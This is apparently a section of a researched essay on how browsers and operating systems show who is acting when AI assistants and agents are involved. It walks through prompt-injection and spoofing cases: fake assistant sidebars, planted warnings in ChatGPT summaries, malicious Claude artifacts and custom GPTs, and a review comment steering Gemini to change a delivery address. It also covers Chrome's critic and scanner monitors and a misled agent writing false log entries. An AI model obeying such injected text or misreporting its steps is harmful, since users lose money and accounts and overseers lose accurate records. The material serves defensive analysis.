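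Other changes on the Quest give wearers fewer chances to see an address. In *Getting Started with WebXR PWAs*, updated in July 2026, Meta tells developers that websites packaged as apps should open straight into immersive mode, without a flat page first. A reply in the developer forum thread *Transition between webxr apps on Quest browser* describes a way to keep wearers in VR while they move from one web address to another, which is the transition the Logo was meant to protect.

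Apple has also introduced a way for a site to surround visitors with a scene without controlling the display. Apple's *Explore immersive website environments in visionOS* (2026) shows a ticket seller's site that puts the customer inside a theatre while the Safari window stays in front. Castillo's *The Best visionOS 27 News Was Not in the Keynote* (2026) explains that a WebXR site draws every frame itself, whereas here the site supplies a 3D model and the browser draws it. WebKit's *Spatial Backdrop Explainer* specifies that the model is always the bottom layer, so it can never cover a system window. The user must agree to the scene, and the browser removes it when the page is no longer showing.

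A thief could still put a picture of a Safari window into the model. The real window would remain in front of it, so the fake would be a duplicate, as with the Logo, but people who keep several windows open might not find an extra one suspicious. The protection is also lost when a video in the scene goes full screen, because Safari hides its window and the address with it.

Apple's approach is the safest where it is possible, because the site never controls the whole display. Games and other WebXR applications need that control, but the system can reserve something else, such as a top layer, a secret or a button. W3C's standard mentions a prompt that wearers can answer only by pressing a reserved hardware button. A site could draw a convincing copy of the prompt, but pressing the button would grant nothing, because the press would go to the system, which would have no such request pending.

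The same choice arises when a user has to approve the actions of an AI agent. Many agents work from screenshots. An agent that could see the whole screen would learn a secret avatar the first time it appeared, and an attacker who controlled the agent through prompt injection could copy the avatar. The agent could not press a physical button, so it could not approve its own actions if the button were the only way to approve them.

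## The fake assistant panel: imitating an AI agent on screen

If a bank's customers take advice from an AI assistant, the thief at bank-login.com can imitate the assistant instead of the bank and use the copy to recommend the site. Many browsers now have an assistant sidebar, a panel where the user can ask about the current page or tell an agent to act on it. The sidebar is the main way to use AI browsers such as Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. Edge, Brave and Firefox also have one.

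### A copy of the sidebar

SquareX's *AI Sidebar Spoofing* describes how an extension, a small program that adds features to a browser, can show Comet's users a fake assistant. SquareX, which sells browser security software, built the extension and published the demonstration on 16 October 2025. It says the attack also works in Edge, Brave and Firefox. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), SquareX's researchers found in early tests that Atlas, which OpenAI launched the following week, was also vulnerable.

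The browser draws the real sidebar outside the web page, while the copy was inside the page. SecurityWeek's *AI Sidebar Spoofing Puts ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Other Browsers at Risk* explains that when the user opened a new tab, the extension added code to the page, and this code drew the panel. Code in a page cannot cover what the browser draws outside it, although TechRadar describes the copy as sitting above the genuine interface. If the real sidebar were open, the user would presumably see both.

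The extension needed a host permission, which lets an extension read and change pages on the sites the permission covers, and a storage permission, which lets it save data in the browser. SquareX points out that many popular extensions ask for both, so the request is unlikely to alarm anyone. SC Media's *AI browser risks demonstrated by PoC sidebar spoofing attack* adds that an attacker could disguise the extension as a password manager or an AI tool. An attacker could also take over a legitimate extension that people already use.

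The fake panel passed the user's questions to a real language model, so someone who tested it with an ordinary question would have received a sensible answer. It added harmful steps only when the user asked for certain kinds of instructions.

The real sidebar consisted of a logo, a text box and replies, all of which a web page can draw, so nothing in it could expose the copy. Unlike the address bar, it was not always on screen. Users could open and close it, so its absence was normal and a forger could supply the missing panel, as Ye and colleagues did with hidden browser bars. The sidebar also had no browser-verified sign of which program was answering. Because it looked the same on every site, the attacker needed only one copy for the whole web.

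### What the copy led users to do

SquareX demonstrated three attacks, each of which began with an ordinary request for help.

| What the user asked | What the copy replied | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|
| How to sell cryptocurrency held at Binance, an exchange | Convincing instructions with a link to a fake Binance sign-in page | The user's password, and with it the account |
| Which file-sharing site to use | A link to the attacker's own app, which requested access to the user's Google account | Full access to Gmail and Google Drive |
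| How to install Homebrew, a tool for adding software to a Mac | The correct instructions with one command replaced | Remote control of the computer |

Software that checks a site's origin would help only with the first attack, where a password manager would not offer the saved password on the fake Binance page. In the second, the user grants access through OAuth, a system that lets an app into an account without the password. The user gives that consent to Google itself, so the origin is correct. In the third, the user pastes a command into a program outside the browser.

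An extension that can change every page is dangerous even without a fake assistant, because it could, for example, record what the user types on a bank's site. The fake sidebar also lets the attacker reach things the extension can't, such as the rest of the computer, by persuading the user to act. OpenAI had barred the agent in Atlas from running code in the browser, downloading files, installing extensions and using other apps on the device. SecurityWeek notes that such safeguards have a limited effect here, because the user, rather than the agent, follows the instructions.

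A website can also include a fake sidebar in its own pages, without an extension. The address bar would then show the attacker's site, and the sidebar would appear only on that site. An extension can draw the sidebar on any site, while the address bar shows that site's genuine address.

In its press release, in CPO Magazine's *AI Sidebar Spoofing Attack* (2025), SquareX calls the copies "pixel-perfect replicas" and infers from this that users would probably believe they were real. SquareX has a product to sell, and a close likeness does not show how many people would be fooled. But the inference is plausible, because fake browser windows fooled most participants in the study by Jackson and colleagues.

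SquareX told SecurityWeek that it had reported its findings to Perplexity and OpenAI. According to SC Media, Perplexity had not replied by the time SquareX published. Neither outlet reported a fix. SquareX, which offers free extension audits, advises companies to limit and audit the extensions their employees install, and to block phishing sites and unapproved apps that ask for risky access to accounts.

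These measures may keep the false panel off a company's computers, but they would not help a user who is looking at one. A browser could make the real sidebar overlap the strip that holds the address bar, as Chrome's notch once did for permission prompts, but users would have to notice when the overlap was missing. They also cannot distrust every assistant that comes from an extension, because OpenAI supplies ChatGPT to Chrome users through one. Slashdot's *ChatGPT Can Peek At Your Chrome Tabs Now* (2026) reports an update that gives ChatGPT access to information from users' open tabs.

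### A stranger's warning in a genuine reply

An attacker who can put words into the real assistant's replies does not need a false panel. *ChatGPhish*, published by the security firm Permiso on 29 May 2026, showed how an attacker could do this when a user asks ChatGPT to summarise a web page. The researchers added instructions to a page, opened it in Firefox and chose the menu command that sends the page to ChatGPT for a summary.

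ChatGPT produced an accurate summary, followed by a notice in the same style about a new device on the user's account, with a link. The notice looked like a security alert from OpenAI, but the page's author had written it and chosen where the link led. This prompt injection changed only what ChatGPT displayed. Permiso got the same result with a project page on GitHub and with a page about Kosovo on its own server. Permiso does not report how often the attack failed or test whether users believed the notice.

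In a second version, the reply contained a QR code instead of a link. If a user scans the code with a phone, the page opens there, so the computer's browser cannot preview the address or compare it with a list of known phishing sites, and its password manager cannot check the page's origin. A password manager on the phone could still check it, if the user has one.

A third version required no click. ChatGPT's web client, the software that displays the conversation, automatically fetched any picture the reply referred to. If the picture was on the attacker's server, the request revealed the user's internet address, the type of browser and when ChatGPT produced the answer. The attacker could use this to confirm that a particular person had read a particular page, and then prepare a more personal attack.

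Permiso stresses that Firefox only passed the page to ChatGPT and was not at fault. The same risk exists wherever an assistant displays links and images from a page without separating them from its own text. The Hacker News (2026) describes a related attack on BrowserOS, an open-source AI browser, in which hidden instructions in an article produced a summary that persuaded the user to approve an authorisation step. BrowserOS's developers fixed the flaw in version 0.32.0.

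OpenAI's response was less clear. Permiso first reported the problem on 29 April, and OpenAI replied the next day that it could not reproduce the problem from the details given. Permiso sent a fuller report on 1 May. The reviewers first classified this report as "not applicable" and later as a duplicate of an earlier one, which suggests that OpenAI already knew of the problem. On 7 May Permiso asked to discuss the wider effects, and its timeline records no answer or fix before publication.

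### Why a reply has no dividing line

A web page can include material from several sites, but the browser can keep each site's material in a separate frame and record its origin. A chat reply loses this record because the language model receives the user's request and the page's text together and writes its answer as a single run of text. The answer uses Markdown, a notation that uses punctuation to indicate links, images and bold type. The client turns the Markdown into a formatted reply with working links and pictures.

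By this stage, the client can tell that the reply contains a link, but the Markdown does not record whether the model wrote the link or copied it from the page. The client displays both kinds of link in the same way, so the whole reply appears to come from the assistant, although a stranger may have written part of it.

In Ye and colleagues' terms, a warning about a new device should be status, but in Permiso's demonstration an outsider supplied it as content. The chat window had no area where only OpenAI could write, so it lacked the first property of the address bar. It also lacked the third, because the notice did not depend on any check of the user's account. Outlook.com's trusted-sender notice had the same weakness.

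The address bar still worked in this case. It showed chatgpt.com, correctly, and so may have made the warning more convincing.

### Displaying content by its source

In TechNadu's *When Third-Party Content Appears Inside ChatGPT Responses, Trust Gets Transferred Unintentionally*, the Permiso researcher Andi Ahmeti argues that training models to resist planted instructions cannot solve the problem alone, because an attacker needs only one instruction to get through. Ahmeti proposes that the client also track where content came from and treat it accordingly. Links from a summarised page should look different from links the assistant generated. The client should not fetch pictures from outside sources automatically, and it should treat a QR code as a web address.

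The rule about pictures is the strongest of these because it works even if the user notices nothing. A client that never requests the attacker's picture cannot reveal who is reading or display the QR code. The different style for links works only if users notice it and know what it means, and the studies of the address bar give little reason to expect that of most people.

The client would also have to work out which links to mark. It can compare the addresses in a reply with those on the page and mark the matches, but a model may alter or combine what it has read. To be safer, the client could mark every link in any reply that draws on an outside page, but an assistant that searches the web would then produce marked links constantly, and users would soon stop noticing the marks. Marking ordinary sentences would be even harder, because a summary is the assistant's wording of someone else's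 claims, and there may be no point at which one author's text ends and the other's begins.

A simpler solution for warnings would be for OpenAI to show real account notices only in a part of the window that replies cannot reach, and to tell users that real notices never appear in a conversation. A reply could still contain a fake notice, but users who knew this rule could recognize it by its location.

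### Pages that strangers publish on an assistant's own site

Attackers have already used AI companies' real sites against the companies' users, and one of those companies labels content by its source. Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* describes a campaign in July 2026 that used a Claude Artifact, a small page that Anthropic's assistant Claude generates and a user can publish on claude.ai. People who searched for the Claude desktop app on Bing found the artifact, which looked like the official download page. Its link led to another site and to malware. The campaign hit more than 29 organisations before the artifact came down.

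Every public artifact carries Anthropic's notice "Content is user-generated and unverified." The notice is accurate, but it does not name the author, and it is the same on a harmless chart as on a fake download page. In the campaign Huntress reported, it failed to protect people in at least 29 organisations. Huntress does not report how many people saw the notice and left, so it may still have protected others.

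In other cases, the attackers published whole conversations. They disguised one on claude.ai as a guide from Apple Support, and a person searching for Claude on a Mac reached it through a sponsored result. In December 2025, a search for how to clear disk space on a Mac led to shared conversations with ChatGPT and Grok. Each conversation included instructions to paste in a command that installed data-stealing software. The advice appeared under a real assistant's name, but an attacker had steered the conversation to that answer before sharing it.

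Attackers can also choose the name that users see. ChatGPT lets people publish their own versions of it, called custom GPTs. *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* (Keverenge, 2026) describes one named "Plus 5.6", which sounded like an official model. Whatever a user typed, it replied that ChatGPT was having problems and offered a link to a "backup domain". The link led to a fake security check with instructions to run a harmful command. *Malicious Custom GPT on chatgpt.com lures users into installing a RAT* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the attackers promoted the GPT through sponsored Google results.

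Huntress, which also discovered this campaign, investigated at least 40 incidents connected to the false security check but could confirm the custom GPT as the starting point in only two. OpenAI reportedly removed one such GPT on 25 September 2026, and researchers found another on 27 September.

The address bar had all four of its properties in these attacks, and visitors to the artifact or the GPT saw a correct address. But an origin identifies a site, and thousands of strangers can publish under the same origin on claude.ai or chatgpt.com. The GPT's author chose the name "Plus 5.6", just as a web page's author chooses the title in its browser tab. A useful indicator would have to show who made the GPT, and the host would have to verify that name first.

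### Apps inside the chat

Companies can now place their own interfaces in a conversation with an AI assistant. A customer of bank.com might ask the assistant about a payment and see a form from the bank instead of a paragraph of text. The Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, argues that plain text removes the brand and design that people recognise a product by. An embedded app restores them, but it supplies its own logo, just as a web page does, and a thief could copy that logo.

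Many of these apps use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. mcp.directory's *MCP Apps Spec 2026* dates the specification for embedded interfaces to 26 January 2026. MCP's documentation distinguishes three parts: the server, which belongs to the company offering the app; the host, which is the chat client; and the view, which is the frame in which the app appears.

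The frame provides the separation that a text reply lacks. According to the copy of the specification on Glama, the host must put the app in a sandbox, which restricts what the app's code can do. The app cannot reach the surrounding page or steal its cookies, the small files that keep a user signed in. The Model Context Protocol proposal also lets the host review an app's template before displaying it and log the messages it exchanges with the app. The host decides whether to require the user's approval when the app tries to use a tool.

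ChatGPT uses a similar frame to preview web pages it has written, and runs them at a different web address from the conversation. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) reports a flaw that let code escape this frame into the user's signed-in session. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 26 October 2026.

Even a frame that securely contains an app may be invisible to the user. panyam's *MCP Apps*, the design document for a developers' toolkit, describes a setting that lets an app request a visible border or no border. If the app expresses no preference, the host decides. Without a border, the user may see an unbroken conversation, even though the software keeps the app separate.

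A host could make up for a missing border by putting the app's name in a label outside the frame, where the app cannot change it. This would give the label the address bar's first property. Whether it had the third would depend on how carefully the host checked who was behind the name. Labels would lack the fourth property across hosts, since each host can design its own.

An app without a border could draw a box that looks like the host's request for approval. Clicking it would approve nothing, as with a fake camera prompt in a browser. A box that asked for the user's ChatGPT password would be more dangerous, because the app would receive whatever the user typed.

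## Gemini in Chrome: an agent that acts across several sites

A genuine assistant on a genuine site can still do something its user did not want. Google's auto browse feature lets Gemini, the assistant in Chrome, scroll, click and type on web pages to complete a task. *Chrome rolling out Gemini 3-powered ‘auto browse’ with Google AI Pro* (9to5Google, 2026) reported its launch on 28 January 2026 for US subscribers to Google's two most expensive AI plans. *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades* (Sood, 2026) described its release to Android users across the United States in August. The same month, *Google adds security controls for AI agents in Chrome* (Tarre, 2026) reported new controls for companies whose staff use such agents. In December, Google extended auto browse to its cheaper AI Plus plan in the United States and India, according to *Chrome’s auto browse feature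 is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (McNeal, 2026). A Google vice president had used it to fill in a school lottery form more than ten pages long.

Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* explains how a task runs. The user types a request, checks the plan that Gemini proposes and clicks "Start Task". Gemini then works in its own tab and lists its steps in a side panel. The user can stop it at any time, or click "Take over task", do some of the work by hand and give the task back. Because Gemini uses the user's browser, it can reach every site where the user is signed in, including bank.com.

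### How Chrome restricts the agent

Parker (2025), who works on Chrome's security team, set out the design in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* shortly before the launch. Parker considers prompt injection the main new threat to browsers with agents. The injected instructions can come from a malicious site, an advertisement on a legitimate one or a stranger's review.

An agent that reads one site and types into another gets around the browser's separation of origins. If a thief's page took control of such an agent, the agent could copy the customer's bank balance into a form on the thief's site.

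To prevent this, Chrome's design gives each task its own list of origins. Gemini may read content from some of them, and on others it may also click and type. If an advertisement comes from an origin that is not on the list, the user still sees it, but Chrome does not send it to the model. The planner, the model that chooses the next action, can propose a new site. A separate check, without access to the content of web pages, decides whether that site is relevant to the task. The first version tracked only the origins where Gemini could act. Google's current help page describes the limit in general terms, as a restriction to the websites and actions relevant to the task.

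A second model, the user alignment critic, checks each action the planner proposes and vetoes any that do not serve the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered text from the web, so a page cannot give it instructions directly. After a veto the planner tries again, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user. Because the critic has limited information, some errors are hard for it to catch. For example, it can veto sending an email when the user wants to buy a kettle, but it cannot easily judge whether the kettle in the basket is good value.

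Another model scans every page for prompt injection while the planner works, and Chrome blocks actions based on content this scanner has flagged. Chrome also lets the planner write only web addresses that are already known and public, because an address can carry private information. For example, just opening thief.example/?balance=4200 would send the balance to the thief.

Google runs automated attacks against these defences and pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach. Parker gives no success rates for the attacks, so outsiders cannot tell how much each layer contributes.

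### Which checks follow fixed rules

Some of these checks always give the same answer in the same situation. Others depend on a model's judgement, which can be wrong and which a cleverly written page may be able to influence.

| Check | What sets it off | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation before a sensitive site, such as a bank | The site is on Google's list | Fixed rule |
| Permission to sign in with a saved password | Gemini needs Google Password Manager | Apparently a fixed rule, since Chrome holds the password and the model never receives it |
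| Limit on addresses the planner writes | The address is not known and public | Fixed rule |
| Adding a site to the task | The planner or the page tries to go there | A model judges relevance, and Chrome enforces the result |
| Pause before a purchase or message | The agent recognises a consequential step | Mainly a model |
| Veto of an action | The action does not fit the user's goal | A model |
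| Block on a suspicious page | The page appears to contain a prompt injection | A model |

A fixed rule works however persuasive a page is, but it covers only the cases its designers foresaw. A small bank missing from Google's list would not trigger the confirmation for sensitive sites. A model might recognise that bank, but it might also fail to recognise a large one. Google's guidance for developers of browser agents (2026) says that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model, and advises combining both kinds of check.

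The same guidance counts a request for the user's confirmation as a fixed safeguard. In Chrome, the request is fixed for a list of sensitive sites, but for purchases it depends on a model detecting that the next click will buy something. Parker wrote that the agent "will try to pause" before such a step. 9to5Google reported more firmly that Gemini requires the user to press the buy button. Google now says, more cautiously, that Gemini "may ask" the user to take over a transaction and could mistakenly complete a purchase without permission. The user is responsible for the result.

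Users also see different information when they confirm a step than when they take it over. Gemini aims to ask for confirmation before it sends a message, submits a form, changes the user's data or schedules an event, and the user then has to judge the action from the assistant's request. For purchases, new accounts and terms of service, Gemini may instead ask the user to take over. A customer who takes over a purchase sees the shop's own order page, with the product, price and delivery address the shop has recorded. This is better evidence than an assistant's summary, provided the customer reads it before clicking.

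### A purchase on three sites

Suppose a customer of bank.com asks Gemini to find a well-reviewed kettle for under $60 and order it. The task involves a review site at reviews.example, a shop at shop.example where the customer has an account, and bank.com, which asks customers to approve card payments on its own page. A thief has posted a comment on the review site instructing any agent that reads it to send the order to the thief's address.

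| Step | Address shown in the tab | Who is acting | What the customer needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer reads the plan and starts the task | The page the customer already had open | The customer | Whether Gemini has understood the product and the price limit, and which sites it will use |
| Gemini reads the reviews | reviews.example | Gemini | Whose text is influencing the choice |
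| Gemini fills the basket and enters the delivery details | shop.example | Gemini, in the customer's account | Which kettle, at what price, going where |
| The customer takes over and places the order | shop.example | The customer | What Gemini entered before handing over |
| The customer approves the payment | bank.com | The customer | Whether the amount and the shop match the order |

The address bar shows the correct web address at every step. If the thief's comment works, Gemini carries the false delivery address from the second step to the third. The list of permitted origins does not prevent this, because both sites are relevant to buying a kettle. The scanner may detect the comment as an attack, or the critic may veto a change of delivery address that the customer never requested. If both fail, the customer can still notice the wrong address on the shop's order page. The bank's page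 does not help, since a bank normally shows the amount and the seller but not the delivery address.

A less ambitious attacker could leave the delivery address unchanged and steer the agent to an inferior kettle at $59, which is within the customer's limit. Nothing on the order page would look wrong. In W3C's *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025), the draft minutes of a discussion on 12 November 2025, one participant pointed out that a price limit does not stop a site from steering an agent to a slightly overpriced product. Sales tricks affect people in different ways, but many customers share one agent, so a trick that works on it once could affect all of them.

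Another participant agreed but thought this was a different problem, and less frightening than a merchant who could make the agent read the user's email. This participant favoured a fixed outer limit on where the agent can act, with models as a possible defence inside it. Chrome's design is similar, except that a model also helps to decide where the outer limit lies.

### Why an address is not enough

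The address bar shows which site the user is on. It correctly shows "shop.example" whether the user, Gemini or a malicious extension has just clicked a button there. To judge an action, the user needs to know who is carrying it out, for whom, and what it will do. The page's origin does not show any of this.

The address bar also shows only one origin, although a task runs across several. In the kettle example, the harmful text came from reviews.example and took effect at shop.example, and a customer who looked only at the second site would see an ordinary order form. A list of the sites in use would help a little, and it would help more if it also showed what information had passed between them. Customers cannot always work this out themselves, because Gemini chooses which sites to visit and may share personal details with those sites.

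Timing is another difficulty. An address stays correct while the page is open, so a customer can check it at any point. A click on "Place order" is over in a moment, and a sign that appears with the click comes too late for the customer to prevent it. An indicator for actions therefore has to come beforehand, as a request for approval, or remain afterwards, as a record. Chrome has both. For records, Gemini's work log lists its steps, and Chrome's history puts a special icon next to the sites Gemini has visited. The history shows that Gemini went to shop.example but not what it ordered there. A record is enough if the customer can cancel the order, but not if Gemini has sent a private document to a stranger.

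The customer may also be reading email in another tab while Gemini shops, and the address bar then shows the email site. 9to5Google presents this background work as a feature, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a demonstration in which the presenter switched to another tab while the agent kept working. Yet Google tells users that monitoring their tasks is the most important way to protect themselves. The advice is sound given the weaknesses of the other checks, but it conflicts with the reason for using an agent. The most expensive plan allows up to 200 tasks a day. If each took five minutes, watching them one after another would take almost 17 hours.

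The user may not always have a tab to watch. Gemini Spark, another Google agent that can use auto browse, may move a task to a remote browser if the user's computer becomes unavailable. The task can then continue after the user closes the laptop, at least until a site requires a sign-in. An icon in the user's own browser can't show the task's progress while it runs remotely, so the user depends on a message or a later record.

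Some people watch browser agents closely. Willison (2025), a software developer who is deeply sceptical of them, watched "like a hawk" while Anthropic's Claude found a setting for him in a web service. He was already worried about prompt injection and knew the system the agent was working on. A customer who hands over a ten-page form to avoid reading it has less reason to follow every step, and may not recognise a harmful one.

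A shop may be as unaware as an inattentive user that Gemini filled the basket. Gemini works inside the customer's signed-in session, so the shop receives the same proof of sign-in as it would for the customer's own clicks and may have no reliable way to tell who acted. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google steers Chrome users to Gemini for product details and reviews* that Gemini can also read up to ten open tabs to answer a question, including shops' product pages, without the seller learning what the customer asked.

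Sites that use WebMCP, which lets a web page offer tools to an agent, may be an exception. Bug0 describes an early proposal in which a form could check a value called agentInvoked to detect that an agent had submitted it. This would help identify agents that use the tool as intended, but an agent that fills in the form by imitating a keyboard and mouse could still look like the customer. A site that wanted proof would need something like a signed request.

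### Where the signs of an agent appear

Chrome shows when Gemini is acting and puts the most useful signs where a web page cannot draw. 9to5Google described a cursor-and-sparkle icon on the task's tab, a notice in the top right corner of the window, a glow around the tab and a list of steps in the side panel. According to Google's help page, a notification also appears at the top of the browser when Gemini needs the user.

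| Sign | Where it appears | Whether a web page can imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| Icon on the task's tab | Browser chrome | In part, because a site chooses its own tab icon |
| Notice that auto browse is active or needs attention | Browser chrome | No, but a page can draw a similar notice in the content area |
| List of steps and "Take over task" request | Side panel outside the page | Yes, inside the page |
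| Glow | Around the task's tab | Yes, a page can draw one inside its own edges |

The thief at bank-login.com could fake these signs, much as an attacker can fake a sidebar, by showing a glow and a panel that asks the customer to sign in for Gemini. The customer is safer ignoring requests inside the page and opening the task from Chrome's "Check your task" notice, because only the genuine button leads to the tab where Gemini is working.

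The absence of these signs is less reliable evidence that no agent is acting, because Chrome displays them for Gemini, but other companies' agents also work in the browser. Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT gets deeper Google Chrome integration including control over tabs*, reported that an update to OpenAI's extension lets users hand over their tabs to ChatGPT. According to Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*, the extension's Work mode can send messages, fill in forms and download files, while its Chat mode only reads. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome is also an extension.

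An extension can put its own icon in the toolbar, label a group of tabs, use a side panel and add marks to a page, but it cannot write in the address bar or turn on Gemini's notice. The toolbar icon and the tab label are in browser chrome, but the extension supplies the picture and the words, much as a site's owner supplies the title of a tab. A web page cannot change them, but a dishonest extension can leave them unchanged while it acts. Marks inside a page are even less reliable because the page's code can copy or remove them. So Chrome itself shows what Gemini is doing, while users mostly have to rely on ChatGPT's and Claude's extensions to report their own activity.

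Chrome has two older notices that do not depend on an agent's honesty. One is a bar that appears above the page when an extension uses the debugger interface, which was made for finding faults in web pages and gives the extension extensive control over them. The bar shows the extension's name and a message that it has started debugging the browser. An extension that clicks buttons by adding its own code to the page does not trigger the bar. Google has also found it hard to tighten the rules for the interface. Cubbins (2026), in *Google rolls back strict Chrome 155 extension restrictions following feedback*, reported that Google withdrew a new restriction after it broke extensions that companies relied on.

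The second notice, Google's *Let your Coding Agent debug your browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP* (2025), announced that coding agents running outside the browser could use the Chrome DevTools Protocol to connect to a session in which the user was already signed in. *When your user is an AI agent*, a post by a member of the Chrome team writing in a personal capacity, explains that this protocol has no authentication of its own. A program that connects can read the cookies, attach to any tab and run code there.

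Chrome therefore adds protections around the protocol. The user must first turn on the connection on a page meant for developers, then approve each program's request in a dialog. The approval ends when the program disconnects or the browser restarts. Developers have asked for lasting approval, but the Chrome team has found no simple way to provide it without also letting other programs on the computer reach the user's data. While a program is connected, Chrome shows a banner that reads "Chrome is being controlled by automated test software."

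That banner has the address bar's first property, because it has a reserved place and the connected program does not write it. Its wording dates from when the software was usually a test. It names neither the agent nor the task, so a customer whose agent is buying a kettle may not realize that the banner refers to that agent. The same post calls agents' browser sessions "mostly unobservable", because many developers do not yet record which pages an agent visited and what data it took.

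### Separating the agent from the browser

Web engineers have long called the browser the "user agent" because it acts for the person using it. At the W3C discussion, John Wilander noted that there was now another agent to consider. Another participant proposed treating the AI agent and the browser as separate, so that the browser could enforce predictable rules on the AI agent, whose behavior is unpredictable.

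One objection was that the browser would then be defending its user against itself. This does sound odd when Google supplies both Chrome and Gemini, and the separation would not protect anyone from a dishonest Google. It makes more sense as a defense against prompt injection. The planner reads text written by strangers, but the code that draws the tab's icon doesn't need to, so a comment on reviews.example could mislead Gemini without also switching off the icon.

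The work log, in which Parker says the agent details each step, is a harder case. If the model writes the entries, a misled Gemini could write "checked the delivery details" after changing them. Chrome could instead build the log from the commands it has carried out, such as the text it typed and the field it typed it into. That log would be accurate but tedious to read, and the user would still have to notice that the delivery address was wrong.

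Requests for approval raise a similar problem. A participant in the W3C discussion noted that if a website asks for confirmation, the agent can click "yes" itself. The browser therefore has to ask somewhere the agent cannot click, such as a panel or dialog outside the page. Another participant considered confirmation fatigue the biggest problem with keeping a person involved. Customers may learn to approve without reading if Gemini asks about every form, but asking rarely means a model has to choose which actions need approval.

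The group also disagreed about what an agent should see. Someone suggested that sites could mark sensitive parts of a page, perhaps with a red box, but conceded that an attacker could fake the box. A site might also misuse the marks, for instance to steer agents to a button with a higher price. One participant argued that an agent should always see what its user sees, because otherwise nobody could diagnose an attack. Chrome hides unrelated advertisements from Gemini despite this drawback. Hiding them gives attackers fewer places to put instructions, but the user may wonder why Gemini has missed something in plain view.

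Another suggestion was for the user to choose at the start of a task which sites the agent could access, with the agent signed out of all others. A year later, Google engineers proposed something similar for agents from any company. Europa Press' *Google propone un sistema de permisos en Chrome para restringir las acciones* (2026) describes their plan to extend WebDriver BiDi, a protocol for automated software tests that gives the connected program almost unlimited control of the browser. In the new "restricted session", an agent would begin with only the default permissions and have to request any others. A list would specify which sites it could visit, which commands it could send and which browser events it could monitor. The browser could mark every tab an AI was operating, and the user could withdraw a permission, pause the session or stop the agent.

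If several browsers adopted the protocol, agents from different companies could trigger the same kind of indicator, and users would not have to trust an agent that used the protocol to announce itself. IT之家's *谷歌拟给浏览器AI加道“权限锁* (2026) gives an example in which the user lets an agent browse a shop but bars it from an outside payment site. With that restriction, Gemini could fill the basket at shop.example in the kettle purchase but could not open bank.com, however convincing the thief's comment was.

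The early-stage proposal would not stop the agent from entering the false delivery address, because the agent would have permission to type at that site. It also cannot distinguish an ordinary button from one that deletes the user's data, so an agent with permission to click on a page may be able to click on either.

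## Qubes OS and Windows: marking the actor in the operating system

An agent that controls the whole desktop can hide Chrome's notices by opening a window on top of them. Chrome cannot prevent this because the operating system decides where every program's window goes. A sign that such an agent cannot cover therefore has to come from the operating system. Qubes OS, a free system for people who need unusually strong security, marks each window with the compartment it comes from. Windows has begun to give agents their own accounts to distinguish their actions from the user's.

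### How Qubes draws a border

Qubes OS divides one computer into virtual machines called qubes, which are simulated computers with their own programs and files. A user might do banking in one, browse the web in another and open strange email attachments in a third. Qubes OS's *Frequently asked questions (FAQ)* explains that malware in the browsing qube does not endanger the banking. All the windows share one desktop, and each has a coloured border and the name of its qube in the title bar.

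According to Qubes OS's *GUI virtualization*, a program in a qube draws its window into memory, never onto the real screen, through a video driver with no hardware behind it. A process in the qube called qubes-gui tracks new and changed windows and reports them to qubes-guid, a process outside the qube that handles the real display. By default, qubes-guid runs in Dom0, the privileged part of the system that manages all the qubes. *Qubes OS Architecture* (Wojtczuk, 2010) already assigned both the graphical interface and administration to Dom0.

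The window manager in Dom0 adds the border and the name, and according to Qubes OS, programs in the qubes cannot fake them. A program can paint its own title bar, but only inside the real border. The forum post *Changing the border color for a VM at runtime* explains how to change the colour from Dom0's command line. Stopping a qube's qubes-guid process makes all that qube's windows disappear, and restarting the process with another colour code brings them back with new borders. A program inside the qube cannot reach that command line, so it can neither remove its border nor change the colour. According to a reply in the forum thread *Client Side Decorations*, Qubes OS is this strict because a qube that controlled its own border could pose as a trusted one and ask for a passphrase.

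Each qube also has a virtual keyboard and mouse instead of the real ones, so an agent working inside a qube can click only on that qube's windows. It cannot answer a prompt displayed by Dom0, which makes Dom0 a good place to ask the user for approval.

A full-screen window would undo much of this, as it does in a browser, because it could show fake windows that appear to belong to other qubes. By default, Qubes therefore does not let a qube take over the whole screen. The user can allow this for a chosen qube, for instance to watch films, or enlarge a single window through Dom0's own controls. The border then disappears, and the user has to rely on a key combination such as Alt+Tab, which Dom0 handles and no qube can intercept.

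### What the colour leaves out

The user decides what each colour means. In an example from the Qubes documentation, a qube for work-related browsing that is not critical to security has a yellow label. Another user might give yellow to something else, and two qubes can share a colour, in which case the user can tell them apart only by name. The border shows where a window comes from but not whether the programs there can be trusted, so it stays yellow even if malware takes over the qube.

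Qubes marks the compartment, or qube, that a window belongs to, but not who is acting in it. An agent gets its own mark only if the user gives it a separate qube. If the agent works in the qube where the user does their banking, its windows have the same border as the user's.

People also have to notice the border. In a 2019 discussion among Qubes developers, Jean-Philippe Ouellet preferred colours to text because a wrong colour is easier to spot when people are tired or in a hurry. *Qubes OS and colored-border spoofing* (toyotabedzrock, 2016), a reader's comment on the news site LWN, suggested stripes or dimmed colours for every window except the one the user is typing in. It recommended that the designers test this with colour-blind users first.

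A label can become false even if no qube can forge it. The window managers in Qubes had a fixed "[Dom0]" tag for windows that belong to no qube. The developers planned to let a separate virtual machine handle the display, which would make the tag false on that machine's windows. In *GuiVM window title prefix*, Marczykowski-Górecki expected that no one would notice if the developers did the job properly, but added, "I still don't like lying in there."

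### A separate account for the agent

Windows runs every program under an account and uses that account to decide which files the program may open. An agent that runs under its user's account can open whatever the user can, and Windows records the agent's actions as the user's. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced a way to separate the agent from the user for Copilot Actions, a feature that lets the assistant Copilot click and type in programs on a PC. Copilot works under its own standard account, without administrator powers, in an "agent workspace" with its own desktop.

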